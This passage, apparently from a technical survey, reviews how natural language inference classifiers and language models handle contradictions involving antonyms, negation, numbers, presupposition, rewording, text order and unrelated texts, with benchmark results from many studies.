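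Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order and keeps its word vectors fixed during training, had a related problem. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "fifth" and "sixth", have similar vectors. The model missed more contradictions when the two words' vectors were more similar, and its accuracy fell from 46% for the least similar group of word pairs to 20% for the most similar.

A simple program that looked up the two words in WordNet, a database of relations between word meanings, scored 85.8%, slightly below the 87.4% it would have scored by always answering "contradiction". The test is a fair measure of whether a model finds contradictions between nearly identical sentences, but it has almost no neutral pairs, so it is a poor measure of whether the model flags harmless differences as contradictions.

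The antonym test in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) gave even lower scores. Naik and colleagues took sentences from MultiNLI's development set and replaced a noun or adjective with its opposite, producing 3,295 pairs, all labelled contradiction. Six models got between 4% and 36% of them right, and about 87% of the errors were false entailments. Some of the labels are wrong, since swapping in an antonym does not always produce a contradiction. But at least two of three annotators accepted the label on 86 of 100 sampled pairs, so label noise explains only a small part of the failure.

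### Negation words and false contradictions

Whether a negation changes the label depends on the other sentence. If two sentences describe the same event, adding "not" to one turns an entailment into a contradiction. Adding it to both leaves them in agreement. For example, "Ann did not sign the lease" entails "The lease was not signed by Ann". If the sentences describe different events, a negation in either usually changes nothing, so "Ann did not sign the lease" is neutral towards "Ann bought a car". A detector that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction will get the first case right and the other two wrong.

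Naik and colleagues classified 100 mistakes made by the best sentence encoder of the time. They attributed 29% to word overlap and 13% to negation words, and found no obvious cause for another 26%. In one negation error, the premise was that enthusiasm for Disney's Broadway production of *The Lion King* "dwindles", and the hypothesis was that the production "is no longer enthusiastically attended". The premise entails the hypothesis, but the model labelled the pair a contradiction.

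To test negation on a larger scale, Naik and colleagues added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in the MultiNLI development set. The phrase is always true, so the correct label stays the same. On matched genres, the six models' accuracy fell from 64–74% to 40–52%. When Naik and colleagues broke down the errors, they found that the models had shifted towards neutral. Entailed and neutral pairs were no more likely than before to be labelled contradictions, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that "not" causes false contradictions.

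Accuracy probably falls because any added phrase reduces the share of words the two texts have in common. Adding "and true is true", which contains no negation, lowered accuracy to between 47% and 58%. The version with "not" lowered each model's accuracy by another 3 to 10 points, so most of the drop came from the extra words. Training on the phrase did not solve the problem. A simple recurrent network retrained with "and false is not true" scored 69% when tested with that phrase and 49% when tested with "green is not red" instead.

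*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* gives more direct evidence that a negation word can produce a contradiction verdict. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for single words that would change an SNLI model's answer when placed in front of any hypothesis. "Nobody" made the Decomposable Attention model label 99.43% of entailed pairs as contradictions. Words chosen to make models miss contradictions had a much weaker effect. The five best lowered accuracy on contradictory pairs by 8 to 19 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

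The result shows how strong the association is, but not how often it causes errors in normal text. "Nobody a man is outdoors" isn't grammatical English, and a reader might well take the first word as a denial. Entailment verdicts are also very fragile. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a later paper with a similar title, the randomly chosen word "sisters" reduced accuracy on entailed SNLI pairs from 91% to 0.6%, almost as low as the 0.1% reached by the search with "mars". Accuracy on contradictions stayed at 60% or higher with every word tried. In an example from *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024), the random word "diners" changes the verdict on an entailed pair to neutral, while "nobody" changes it to contradiction, which suggests that negation words push the model towards contradiction in particular. For ordinary sentences, Ravuru and Srivastava's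 figure of about eight points is a better guide to the size of the effect.

### Negation of part of a clause

In "They saw not one but three dolphins", the "not" applies only to "one", so the clause as a whole still affirms that they saw dolphins. Linguists call this sub-clausal negation, and it is hard for a model that reacts to the presence of "not".

Truong, Cohn and colleagues (2022), in *Not another Negation Benchmark*, built NaN-NLI, a test of 258 premise-hypothesis pairs involving negation. They took the premises from a standard grammar of English and wrote about five hypotheses for each, changing as few words as possible. They then took a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI and compared its results on NaN-NLI with its results on two other sets. One consists of MultiNLI pairs that already contain a negation. In the other, NegNLI, researchers had added "not" to the main verb of the premise,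 the hypothesis or both.

| RoBERTa's F1 | MultiNLI pairs with negation | NegNLI | NaN-NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Entailment | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Neutral | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Overall | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

The scores in the first column overstate how well models handle negation, because in those pairs the negation word is itself a clue to the label. When researchers added the negation afterwards, F1 for contradiction fell by 0.20. On NaN-NLI, RoBERTa's errors were mostly pairs wrongly labelled entailment, not contradiction as one might expect from sentences full of "not". This is probably because the two texts are so similar that overlap outweighed the negation. The neutral figure is based on only 44 pairs.

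Truong and colleagues list examples of both kinds of error from a RoBERTa model with extra training on NegNLI. Given "Not even then did he lose patience", the model labelled "Only then did he lose patience" an entailment, although the sentences contradict each other. Given "I found his story not wholly convincing", it labelled "I did not find his story wholly not convincing" a contradiction, although the second sentence follows from the first.

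The difficulty varies a lot with the construction. That model got 56% of the pairs wrong when "not" applied to a quantity ("not all", "not many", "not two years ago") and 42% when it came before an already negative adjective ("not unattractive"). It made no errors on coordinations such as "not on Friday but on Saturday", and got 7% wrong where "not" applied to a prepositional phrase, as in "Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed". It got all the hypotheses right for only 14 of the 48 premises. The test contains far more of these constructions than ordinary prose does, so its scores are a poor guide to how often a detector will fail on real documents. The test is more useful as a list of wordings to check by hand, and contracts and policies contain phrases like "not all" and "not more than".

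### How language models compute negation

Two studies from 2026 look inside models to find out how they process "not". Both use general language models that generate text from left to right, so their results may not carry over to fine-tuned classifiers like BART-MNLI.

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They counted a model as right when it scored the correct answer above the answer that fits the other prompt. The models were right on 92% to 97% of the positive prompts and 45% to 58% of the negative ones; guessing would give 50%. In at least 95% of cases, the "not" shifted the scores in the right direction, but often by too little to change the answer.

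Zhou and colleagues traced the failure to attention in the middle and late layers. Attention is the mechanism that moves information from one word's position to another. Some attention components in these layers promote whatever is associated with the negated word, so "amphibian" leads to "frog" with or without a "not" before it. When the researchers stopped later layers from drawing on earlier words, accuracy on the negative prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. They chose the best starting layer for each model on the same prompts, so the gain is somewhat overstated. The improvement still shows that the models had computed useful information that later layers then overrode.

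Zhou and colleagues followed the computation step by step in Llama 3.1 8B. By the fourth layer, information about the "not" has reached the position of the word it negates. Around layer 14, attention passes on a representation of the whole negated phrase, which for "not gas" promotes the word "solid". They found promoted alternatives like this in more than 80% of examples, and suppression of the negated concept itself in more than 30%. The model therefore seems to process negation mainly by promoting an alternative and less by suppressing the original concept.

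The error in the sentence completion task is to ignore a negation, which in a pair of texts would lead to a missed contradiction. Classifiers trained on SNLI and MultiNLI can also make the opposite error and give negation too much weight.

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, study inference itself. They propose that a model answers two separate questions: whether the two texts describe the same event, and whether both affirm it or both deny it. Let $m$ be 1 if the events match and 0 if they do not, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be +1 for an affirmative text and −1 for a negated one. The verdict then depends on

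$$r = m \, p_1 \, p_2$$

where +1 means that the claim is true, −1 that it is false and 0 that nothing follows. If both texts are negated, the product is +1, so two negatives agree. If the events differ, $m$ is 0 and negation has no effect.

Doan and colleagues first tested whether seven open models behave like this on simple sentences such as "John did not visit PlaceA". Three models, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 12B, scored above 85% on all the tests. The other four scored below 60% when the events did not match, often answering true or false when neither followed. When a prompt contained three statements and only one was relevant, Qwen3-8B chose the right answer 99% of the time and Phi-4 Mini 89%. Adding or removing a negation in the relevant statement shifted Qwen3-8B's preference between true and false 37 times as much as doing so in an irrelevant one.

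They then looked for the two quantities inside Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. For each quantity, they searched for a small part of the model's internal state that carries it, copied that part from one prompt into another, and checked whether the answer changed as the formula predicts. It did in more than 99% of cases for agreement in polarity, $p_1 p_2$, and in 88% to 91% for event matching. In a stricter test, they started from a prompt with no matching event and tried to produce a verdict of true or false. Copying both parts produced the intended verdict in 63% to 98% of cases, while copying either part alone did so in at most 12.5%.

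That is good evidence that the two quantities interact, but not that the model multiplies them. The part for polarity worked reliably only between two prompts if the events matched in both or in neither. The formula also covers only simple negation. "No one visited PlaceA" contradicts "John visited PlaceA", but because the subjects differ, the formula counts them as different events and gives "nothing follows". The theory therefore doesn't cover "nobody" and "no one", which a contradiction detector has to handle.

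### What newer models get right

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models newer than those that failed the first tests, with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters, and ran the same tests on them. The last column of the table below gives the best score on each test among models with at least 85% accuracy on their ordinary test set, so the best model can differ from row to row.

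| Test | Models of 2018 and 2019 | Best score in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| One word replaced (Glockner and colleagues) | 52–66% | 97.9% |
| HANS, lexical overlap | about 50% | 98.9% |
| HANS, constituent | about 50% | 71.2% |
| HANS, subsequence | about 50% | 70.3% |
| Antonyms (Naik and colleagues) | 6–36% | 89.1% |
| "And true is true" added | 47–58% | 83.1% |
| "And false is not true" added | 40–52% | 76.8% |

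(The HANS figures cover entailed and non-entailed pairs together, so a model that always answers "entailment" gets 50%.)

The newer models classify most of the one-word replacements correctly, and many do so regardless of size or design. On antonyms, the best score is about as high as the quality of the labels allows. A detector built on one of these models should therefore catch most conflicts like "approved" and "rejected". Smaller models can also do well on the overlap pairs. DeBERTa-v3-base, which has 184 million parameters, less than half as many as BART-MNLI, reached 98.5% on them after training on MultiNLI. Gupta and colleagues did not test BART.

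Sentence structure and negation remain harder. The best models still misclassified nearly three in ten of the subsequence and constituent pairs in HANS, although debiasing and better training data can raise those scores. The phrase with "not" lowered the best model's score by about 14 points compared with the unaltered pairs, and the phrase without it lowered the score by about 7. Gupta and colleagues do not report which wrong labels the models assigned, so it is unclear how many of these errors are false contradictions.

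They also ran a set of diagnostic pairs sorted by linguistic phenomenon. The best scores were 94% on double negation, 91% on negative prefixes such as "un-" and 77% on ordinary negation. The lowest score in the set, 30%, was on sentences where a negation or similar word reverses the usual direction of entailment. For example, "A dog is outdoors" entails "An animal is outdoors", but "No animal is outdoors" entails "No dog is outdoors". A model that has learned only that the more general word follows from the more specific one will get the second pair wrong. On ANLI, whose writers could combine any difficulties, the best score was 66% in the first round and 50% in the third.

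Later tests also found errors with negation, at least in small models. Doan and colleagues tested models on 155 groups of four related pairs based on MultiNLI, with a negation in the premise, the hypothesis, both or neither. Qwen3-8B got 80% of the pairs right and Phi-4 Mini 55%. A model can get some pairs in each group right by reacting to "not" without considering the two texts together, so getting all four right is a stricter test. Qwen3-8B got all four right in 55% of the groups and Phi-4 Mini in 18%.

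## Contradictions that require reasoning, and labels that change with wording

Newer classifiers rarely miss a contradiction made by swapping one word for its opposite, such as "approved" for "rejected". But documents often conflict without such a pair of words. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, who proposed the looser definition of contradiction, also sorted contradictions into seven types.

| Type | Example | What comparing words can do |
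|---|---|---|
| Antonym | The mayor supports the toll. / The mayor opposes the toll. | Catch it, if the model knows the two words are opposites |
| Negation | The ferry sailed on Monday. / The ferry did not sail on Monday. | Catch it, if the rest of the sentence matches |
| Number or date | The storm killed 12 people. / The storm killed 30 people. | Find the difference, but not tell whether it matters |
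| Factive or modal word | The thieves failed to open the safe. / The thieves opened the safe. | Miss it, unless the model knows what "failed to" implies |
| Structure | Khan succeeded Lopez as chair. / Lopez succeeded Khan as chair. | Miss it, because the words are the same |
| Wording | The inquiry found no fault with the minister. / The inquiry accuses the minister of lying. | Catch it only if "no fault" and "accuses" stand out as opposed |
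| World knowledge | Maya was born in 1995. / Maya voted in the 2004 election. | Miss it, because nothing in the text gives the voting age |

Later tests suggest that mismatched numbers are harder to detect than De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning thought. They considered them relatively simple to detect, along with antonyms and negation.

### Numbers and quantities

Number mismatches made up 29% of the contradictions that de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning collected from Wikipedia and Google News, but only 8.8% of those in an older entailment dataset. *EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) cites both figures as a reason to test numbers separately.

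Two numbers can differ without conflicting, as in "The crash killed 79 people" and "The crash killed at least 50". Numbers can also refer to different things. In one of Ravichander and colleagues' examples, insurgents kill seven US soldiers and four Iraqi policemen in one text, and seven US soldiers and at least ten Iraqis are dead in the other. A program that compared the seven with the ten would wrongly find a conflict.

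Other pairs need a calculation. In one news report, a candidate named Dewhurst had 48% of the vote with 99.6% of precincts counted, and the hypothesis was that he failed to get 50%. If the precincts were equal in size and he won every remaining vote, he would finish with 0.996 × 48% + 0.4%, or about 48.2%. The hypothesis therefore follows, and a claim that he won a majority would contradict the report.

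Ravichander and colleagues put together five test sets and used them to evaluate nine models trained on MultiNLI. They also built Q-REAS, a program that extracts each quantity with its unit, discards pairs of quantities with incompatible units, and looks for an equation that produces the hypothesis's number from those in the premise. The table compares Q-REAS with the two strongest neural models, BERT and the first version of OpenAI's GPT.

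| Test | Pairs | Always the commonest label | BERT | GPT | Q-REAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from older entailment datasets | 166 | 57.8% | 57.2% | 68.1% | 56.6% |
| News articles and their summaries | 968 | 50.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% | 61.1% |
| Economics headlines from Reddit | 250 | 58.4% | 49.6% | 52.4% | 50.8% |
| "More than" and "less than" | 7,500 | 33.3% | 36.9% | 36.4% | 63.3% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 722 | 50.0% | 42.2% | 50.0% | 71.5% |

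The last two rows isolate the handling of numbers. In one word problem, Gary has 73 dollars and spends 55 on a pet snake. The hypothesis states that he has 18 dollars left, which is correct, or gives a wrong amount close to 18, which is a contradiction. GPT did no better than guessing on these pairs, and BERT did worse. Both did well on the news pairs, but a follow-up test suggests that this had little to do with numbers. Ravichander and colleagues took 218 entailed news pairs and changed a number in the hypothesis, for example from 79 deaths to 80. GPT's accuracy fell from 72% to 51%, while Q-REAS's rose from 75% to 98%. About 43% of GPT's errors on the changed pairs were neutral labels. The rest must have been entailment labels, so GPT labelled roughly 28% of the changed pairs as entailed.

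These models date from 2019 or earlier, but BART-MNLI is from the same period and was trained on the same pairs. Those pairs provide little training in arithmetic because of how crowdworkers wrote them. A worker who needs a false sentence about two dogs in a field can write that they are on a couch, which requires no arithmetic. VitaminC is more useful here, since nearly half of its real revisions change a number.

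### Presupposition and implicature

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "Jo's cat yawned" presupposes that Jo has a cat, and so do "Jo's cat didn't yawn" and "Did Jo's cat yawn?" All three therefore conflict with "Jo doesn't have a cat", although none states that Jo has one. An implicature is something a sentence suggests but doesn't strictly mean. "Jo ate some of the cake" suggests that Jo left some, but the speaker could add "in fact, all of it" without contradiction.

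MultiNLI contains very few examples of presupposition or implicature. For *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) had three experts in semantics and pragmatics examine 200 MultiNLI pairs. At least two of the experts agreed on eight presuppositions and three implicatures, and only one of these eleven was of a kind that the paper tests.

Jeretič and colleagues built the ImpPres test by filling sentence templates from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items, which produced over 25,000 pairs. They tested a BERT model trained on MultiNLI. It always inferred from a sentence about Jo's cat that Jo has a cat, but it almost never inferred from "Both flowers that bloomed died" that exactly two flowers had bloomed. They also put the presupposing sentence inside a negation, a question, a possibility or an "if" clause. In cases where BERT had handled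 the simpler versions correctly, it recognised the denial of the presupposition as a contradiction over 90% of the time. BERT was poor at neutral pairs, such as a question about Jo's cat followed by "Amy has a cat", and no model was reliably better than chance on them.

Most of the implicature results provide little evidence about pragmatics because BERT did not distinguish the words well enough. It treated "good" and "excellent" as synonyms, and did the same with "or" and "and". It did distinguish "some" from "all". On those pairs, its label fit the reading that includes the implicature 55% of the time, the strictly literal reading 36% of the time, and neither reading 9% of the time.

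Kabbara and Cheung (2022), in *Investigating the Performance of Transformer-Based NLI Models on Presuppositional Inferences*, looked more closely at the presupposition results. On pairs with possessives, such as "Rose's bird did alarm Peter" and "Rose has a bird", BERT found 99% of the contradictions but got only 31.5% of the neutral pairs right. It labelled 941 of the 1,900 pairs as contradictions when only about 600 are, so its precision was roughly 63%, a weakness that measuring recall alone would miss.

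They then deleted the possessed noun from each premise, turning "Alice's painting is amazing" into "Alice is amazing". Every pair became neutral because the premise no longer mentioned the possession. BERT still labelled 37% of the pairs contradictions, including 529 of the 941 that it had labelled that way before. The "doesn't" in hypotheses like "Alice doesn't have a painting" is a likely cause. RoBERTa did worse, classifying only 35% of the changed pairs correctly.

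Kabbara and Cheung also use a sample of sentences like "It is Helen that talked about Cheryl". BERT was right on every pair whose hypothesis contained "no one" and on 53% of the others, which they take as a sign that it was reacting to the phrase. But "No one talked about Cheryl" does contradict the premise, so a model that understood both sentences would also get it right. The deleted possessives are stronger evidence because the correct label changes while the hypothesis stays the same.

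Presuppositions inside conditionals are harder still, partly because linguists disagree about them. Most people conclude from "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" that Theo is married, so the sentence conflicts with "Theo has never married". Standard theories predict only the weaker conclusion that Theo has a wife if he hates sonnets. *Let's CONFER* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18,000 pairs built from five kinds of conditional. RoBERTa and DeBERTa models trained on MultiNLI did poorly on them, and further training on existing inference data often made the results worse.

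In a follow-up, *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026) trained four models on CONFER and found that their answers broadly matched human judgements. However, nearly all the human labels in this test are entailments and none are contradictions, so a model could match most of them by always answering "entailment". Azin and colleagues also examined which words influenced the predictions and concluded that the models were matching shallow patterns.

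### Time and changing roles

A photo caption describes a single moment. SNLI's annotators assumed that both captions described the same scene, so a caption that says a man is sitting always contradicts one that says he is running. In a police report, both can be true, since he may have sat on a bench at noon and run for a bus at one. A classifier that has learned from captions that sitting excludes running may ignore the times and label the two statements a contradiction.

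The person holding a role can also change. "Lopez chairs the committee" and "Khan chairs the committee" conflict if they describe the same week, but not if one comes from the 2019 minutes and the other from the 2024 minutes. A classifier that receives only the two sentences cannot tell which case it has. Even when the text includes dates, it may need several steps of reasoning. Suppose one document says that Khan took over from Lopez in 2021, and another says that Lopez chaired a meeting in 2023. To find the conflict, a reader has to know that a committee normally has one chair, work out that 2023 falls within Khan's term, and assume that Lopez did not return or stand in for a day. The last assumption is uncertain, so the pair is a contradiction only under the looser definition.

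Fewer tests cover reasoning about time than reasoning about numbers. Ravichander and colleagues left out pairs that required only reasoning about time because they considered it to take specialised knowledge. ImpPres comes closest, with its verbs for a change of state. For example, "Amanda left" presupposes that Amanda was there before, so the two texts describe different times. Kabbara and Cheung found that BERT got 30.4% of these pairs right and RoBERTa 36.1%, both below the 42% that a model would get by always answering "neutral". When the same verb appeared in both texts, as in "Rene might have hidden" and "Rene hid", BERT wrongly answered "entailment" in 85% of the sampled cases. This looks like the word-overlap shortcut again. BERT had the same trouble in HANS, where it accepted every swap of subject and object as an entailment.

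### Rewording the hypothesis

A classifier can also label a pair correctly and then change its answer when someone rewords the hypothesis. In *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) measured how often this happens in six models trained on MultiNLI, including BART-large. They kept only the pairs that a model had classified correctly, and used the language model Flan-T5-XL to rephrase each hypothesis without changing its meaning. They accepted a new version only if the classifier under test predicted that it and the original entailed each other. For example, "Sweat built up upon his face" became "The sweat had built up on his face".

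Five accepted versions of each hypothesis were each paired with the unchanged premise. The table gives the share of original pairs for which at least one of the five versions changed the label.

| Test set | BART-large | RoBERTa-large | DeBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 12.4% | 11.6% | 11.5% |
| SNLI | 15.5% | 15.0% | 13.4% |
| ANLI, first round | 42.9% | 35.0% | 37.9% |
| ANLI, second round | 51.9% | 42.8% | 44.0% |
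| ANLI, third round | 51.4% | 45.0% | 44.7% |

A single rewording is less likely to change the label than these figures suggest, because a pair counts as changed if any one of its five rewordings changes the label. For BART-large on MultiNLI, the share of individual rewordings that changed the label must lie between 2.5% and 12.4%. On ANLI, BART-large classified only 32% to 46% of the original pairs correctly, so many of those answers were probably correct by chance, and it is unsurprising that rewording changed them.

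Arakelyan and colleagues report that about half of the label changes on MultiNLI, and more than half on the other datasets, were to the opposite label. This overstates the problem, because neutral has no opposite and they counted every change away from it as a change to the opposite label. The figures for entailment and contradiction are lower. Averaged over the six models, at least one rewording changed the label of 11.2% of MultiNLI's contradictions, but only 3.7% changed to entailment. Rewording also turned 2.8% of MultiNLI's entailments, and 9.5% of SNLI's, into contradictions. A contradiction detector will therefore miss some true contradictions when they are reworded, mostly by labelling them neutral, and will report a smaller number of false ones between texts that agree.

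Larger models were only slightly more stable. On MultiNLI the rate was 13.8% for the base version of DeBERTa and 11.5% for both larger ones. DistilBART, a compressed BART, was the least stable at 16.8%. The models were less confident about the rewordings that changed their answer, so at least some of these pairs were probably close to the boundary between two labels.

Some label changes may be correct, because a paraphrase can shift the meaning. Arakelyan and colleagues had two people compare 100 originals with their paraphrases, and they judged 99% to be equivalent. But each hypothesis has five paraphrases, so even if only 1% of paraphrases are faulty, up to 5% of hypotheses could have a faulty one. With a sample of 100, the true error rate could easily be 3%, and then up to 15% of hypotheses could be affected, more than the share that changed label on MultiNLI. Faulty paraphrases are unlikely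 to explain every label change, since each would also have to change the correct label for its premise. But the human check is too small to show how many they do explain, and it did not focus on the paraphrases that had changed a label.

### Replacing a word in both texts

In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) raise the related objection that paraphrasing a hypothesis also changes its grammar and how many words it shares with the premise, and either change could lower a model's accuracy. Their method avoids this by taking a word that occurs in both texts and replacing it with the same new word in each. If the premise is "A boy is running through a park" and the hypothesis is "A boy is asleep", "boy" can become "man" in both. The sentences describe something different, but the reasoning and the label stay the same.

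The new words come from language models that fill in a blank. Zgreabăn and colleagues kept a suggestion only if it had the same part of speech as the original word, was more probable than that word in both sentences, and did not already occur in either. They drew 20 variants each for 2,222 pairs from SNLI's test set and repeated the draw ten times. When they checked 100 variants by hand, 91 were good. An earlier check of other variants had found "The short player is tall", where the new word turns a neutral pair into a contradiction.

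Average accuracy hardly changed. A BART-large model trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI got 91.9% of the original pairs and 90.5% of the variants right. When Zgreabăn and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model got at least 18 of its 20 variants right, BART-large scored 6 points lower than on the originals, and the 13 models lost between 4 and 9 points. They conclude that the models generalise poorly, but a milder reading is also possible. Models got at least 18 variants right for about 93% of the pairs they had originally classified correctly, and some of the remaining failures must be due to faulty variants, which made up about 9% of the total. Of the 31 pairs for which no model got any variant right, only 29% had a correct label in SNLI.

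MERGE and the paraphrase study use different measures, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, MERGE suggests that classifiers are fairly stable when word overlap and grammar stay fixed. This finding is of limited use for comparing documents, because two authors seldom describe an event in the same words.

### Swapping the two texts

Swapping the order of two texts does not change what either one means. Contradiction is symmetric, so a correct verdict on whether they contradict each other must stay the same after the swap. This also holds under the looser definition, because order does not affect how unlikely two statements are to be true together.

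People do not always give a pair the same label when the premise and hypothesis are swapped. SICK, a dataset of simplified photo captions, includes "The blond girl is dancing behind the sound equipment" and the same sentence with "in front of". The pair is labelled contradiction when the "behind" sentence is the premise, but neutral when the "in front of" sentence is. Kalouli, Real and de Paiva, in *Correcting Contradictions*, found 611 pairs among SICK's 9,840 that are labelled contradiction in only one order. In the other order, 603 of them are labelled neutral and eight are labelled entailment. Each annotator had seen a pair in one order only, and the instructions did not specify whether "a little boy" in one caption was the same boy as in the other. Some annotators assumed that he was and others did not.

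A classifier can give asymmetric answers for another reason, which the implicature of "some" illustrates.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Literal label | Label with the implicature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo ate some of the cake. | Jo ate all of the cake. | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Jo ate all of the cake. | Jo ate some of the cake. | Entailment | Contradiction |

Both readings are defensible, but under either one, whether the two sentences contradict each other doesn't depend on their order. Jeretič and colleagues found that BERT gave the contradiction label more often when "some" came first, so it was not applying either reading consistently. A program that compares documents with such a model could flag a conflict or miss it depending on which file it loaded first.

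Prompted language models can be inconsistent too. For *Math Natural Language Inference* (de Paiva, Gao and colleagues, 2025), three of the researchers wrote hypotheses for sentences from abstracts in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. In one contradictory pair, a paper considers a problem and the hypothesis is that the problem "is not discussed". The researchers checked whether language models' contradiction verdicts held when the two sentences were swapped, and 49 of 495 (about 10%) did not. (They describe the total as five times 93, which is 465, but the share is about a tenth either way.) The models date from 2024 or earlier. They were run only once, so some of the differences may be random variation between answers.

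Scoring each pair in both orders is an easy way to find unreliable labels, but it misses mistakes that a model makes in both orders. The models that de Paiva and colleagues tested had most trouble with neutral pairs, and Llama 3 labelled 35% of them contradictions. In one difficult pair, the premise was that a mathematical object is known to have a certain property "in the nilpotent case", and the hypothesis was that the object is not known to have it. The models ignored the restriction to one case, and without it the two sentences differ only by a "not".

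## Why unrelated texts are labelled as contradictions

Bowman and colleagues print a sample pair from SNLI with the premise "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and the hypothesis "A man is driving down a lonely road". All five annotators chose contradiction. They are right if both sentences describe the same car on the same road, since a road with a crowd beside it is not lonely. But nothing in the sentences shows that the car or the road is the same. If the two sentences appeared in different newspapers, a reader would assume that both could be true.

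Annotators assume that the premise and hypothesis describe the same people, things and events, which Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) call reference determinacy in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*. Making or dropping this assumption causes problems either way. Without it, a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific is neutral towards one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic, and Bowman and colleagues note that only broad universal statements could contradict each other. But if annotators do assume a shared event, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because one event cannot be both. Bowman and colleagues made the assumption and kept it reasonable by having workers write about one photo at a time. It becomes a problem when someone runs the trained model on two texts that were not written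 as a pair.

### What the training pairs leave out

If texts about different events cannot contradict each other, the probability that two texts do so is

$$P(\text{contradiction}) = P(\text{same event}) \times P(\text{contradiction} \mid \text{same event})$$

Suppose two captions from a large photo archive have a 1% chance of describing the same photo. One has two women hiking and the other has two women in a living room. If they did describe the same photo, the probability that they conflict would be, say, 98%. The probability of a real contradiction is then 0.01 × 0.98, or about 1%. A model trained on SNLI is likely to output something close to 98%, because its training data always treated the two sentences as describing the same photo, so learning to estimate the chance that they do would not have reduced its training loss.

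The training data may even encourage models to label unrelated texts as contradictions. SNLI's writers tended to add a detail when writing neutral sentences and to change the place or activity when writing contradictions. A change of subject was therefore a sign of contradiction in the data, and two unrelated captions also differ in subject.

In *PropSegmEnt* (2022), a dataset that compares statements from one document with the whole of another, annotators had to judge from the context whether the two documents referred to the same things, rather than assume it. They found very few contradictions, although the documents came from clusters about the same event or subject. Most of these contradictions concerned facts that do not change over time, such as whether the San Francisco 49ers joined the National Football League in 1949 or 1950. The way annotators judged reference only partly explains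 the low number, because the documents also mostly agreed on the facts.

### Collecting and labelling RefNLI

To test models on texts that may be unrelated, Chen and colleagues took claims from FEVER and VitaminC and used a keyword search to retrieve ten Wikipedia passages for each. They paired each claim with every sentence in its passages and ran a widely used RoBERTa model, trained on several NLI datasets, on the pairs. Sentences from outside the correct Wikipedia page should rarely support or refute a FEVER claim, but on these sentences RoBERTa predicted contradiction much more often than entailment, even when the claim was true.

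They drew a random sample of the pairs that had a sentence from the wrong page and that RoBERTa had labelled entailment or contradiction. They labelled 1,143 of these by hand to make the RefNLI test set. Besides the usual three labels, they used "ambiguous" for pairs whose label depends on what a word refers to.

| Claim (hypothesis) | Evidence (premise), shortened | Correct label | RoBERTa's label |
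|---|---|---|---|
| Sabbir Khan made his directorial debut in 2001. | He made his directorial debut in 2009. | Ambiguous | Contradiction |
| Wales has a large region rich in coal deposits. | Explorers have found likely deposits of rare-earth elements. | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Same Old Love is a work of music. | "Same Old Love" was performed on several television shows. | Entailment | Contradiction |
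| Buffy the Vampire Slayer is exclusively a Japanese television series. | The Buffy comics are based on the television series. | Contradiction | Entailment |

The first pair is a contradiction if "he" is Sabbir Khan and neutral if he is someone else. The second is neutral wherever the deposits are, because coal is not a rare-earth element. The instructions told annotators to imagine that a language model had produced the claim, and to decide whether the evidence justified telling a user that it was true, that it was false, or neither. If the evidence gave only a surname and did not make clear whose it was, they chose "ambiguous". One researcher labelled each pair and another checked it. Three of the researchers also labelled a sample of 102 claims independently, and their agreement was high (Fleiss's kappa was 0.83).

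The result was 905 neutral pairs, 135 ambiguous ones, 66 contradictions and 37 entailments. RoBERTa had labelled every pair as entailment or contradiction, so at most 103 of its 1,143 labels (9%) were correct.

### False contradictions by training set

Chen and colleagues then trained T5-large, a general-purpose language model, on five NLI datasets, separately and in combination, and tested each version on RefNLI. For comparison, they prompted Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a language model from 2023, with eight worked examples. The counts below are calculated from their reported precision and recall. The totals add up to 1,008 pairs, so the scores leave out the 135 ambiguous ones, for which none of the three labels would be correct.

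| Training data | Contradictions found (of 66) | False contradictions | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 62 | 676 | 8.4% | 0.72 |
| MultiNLI | 62 | 506 | 10.9% | 0.88 |
| ANLI | 60 | 255 | 19.0% | 0.92 |
| VitaminC | 55 | 225 | 19.6% | 0.87 |
| FEVER | 9 | 134 | 6.3% | 0.58 |
| All five | 61 | 326 | 15.8% | 0.91 |
| All except MultiNLI | 60 | 209 | 22.3% | 0.90 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (prompted) | 39 | 67 | 36.8% | not available |

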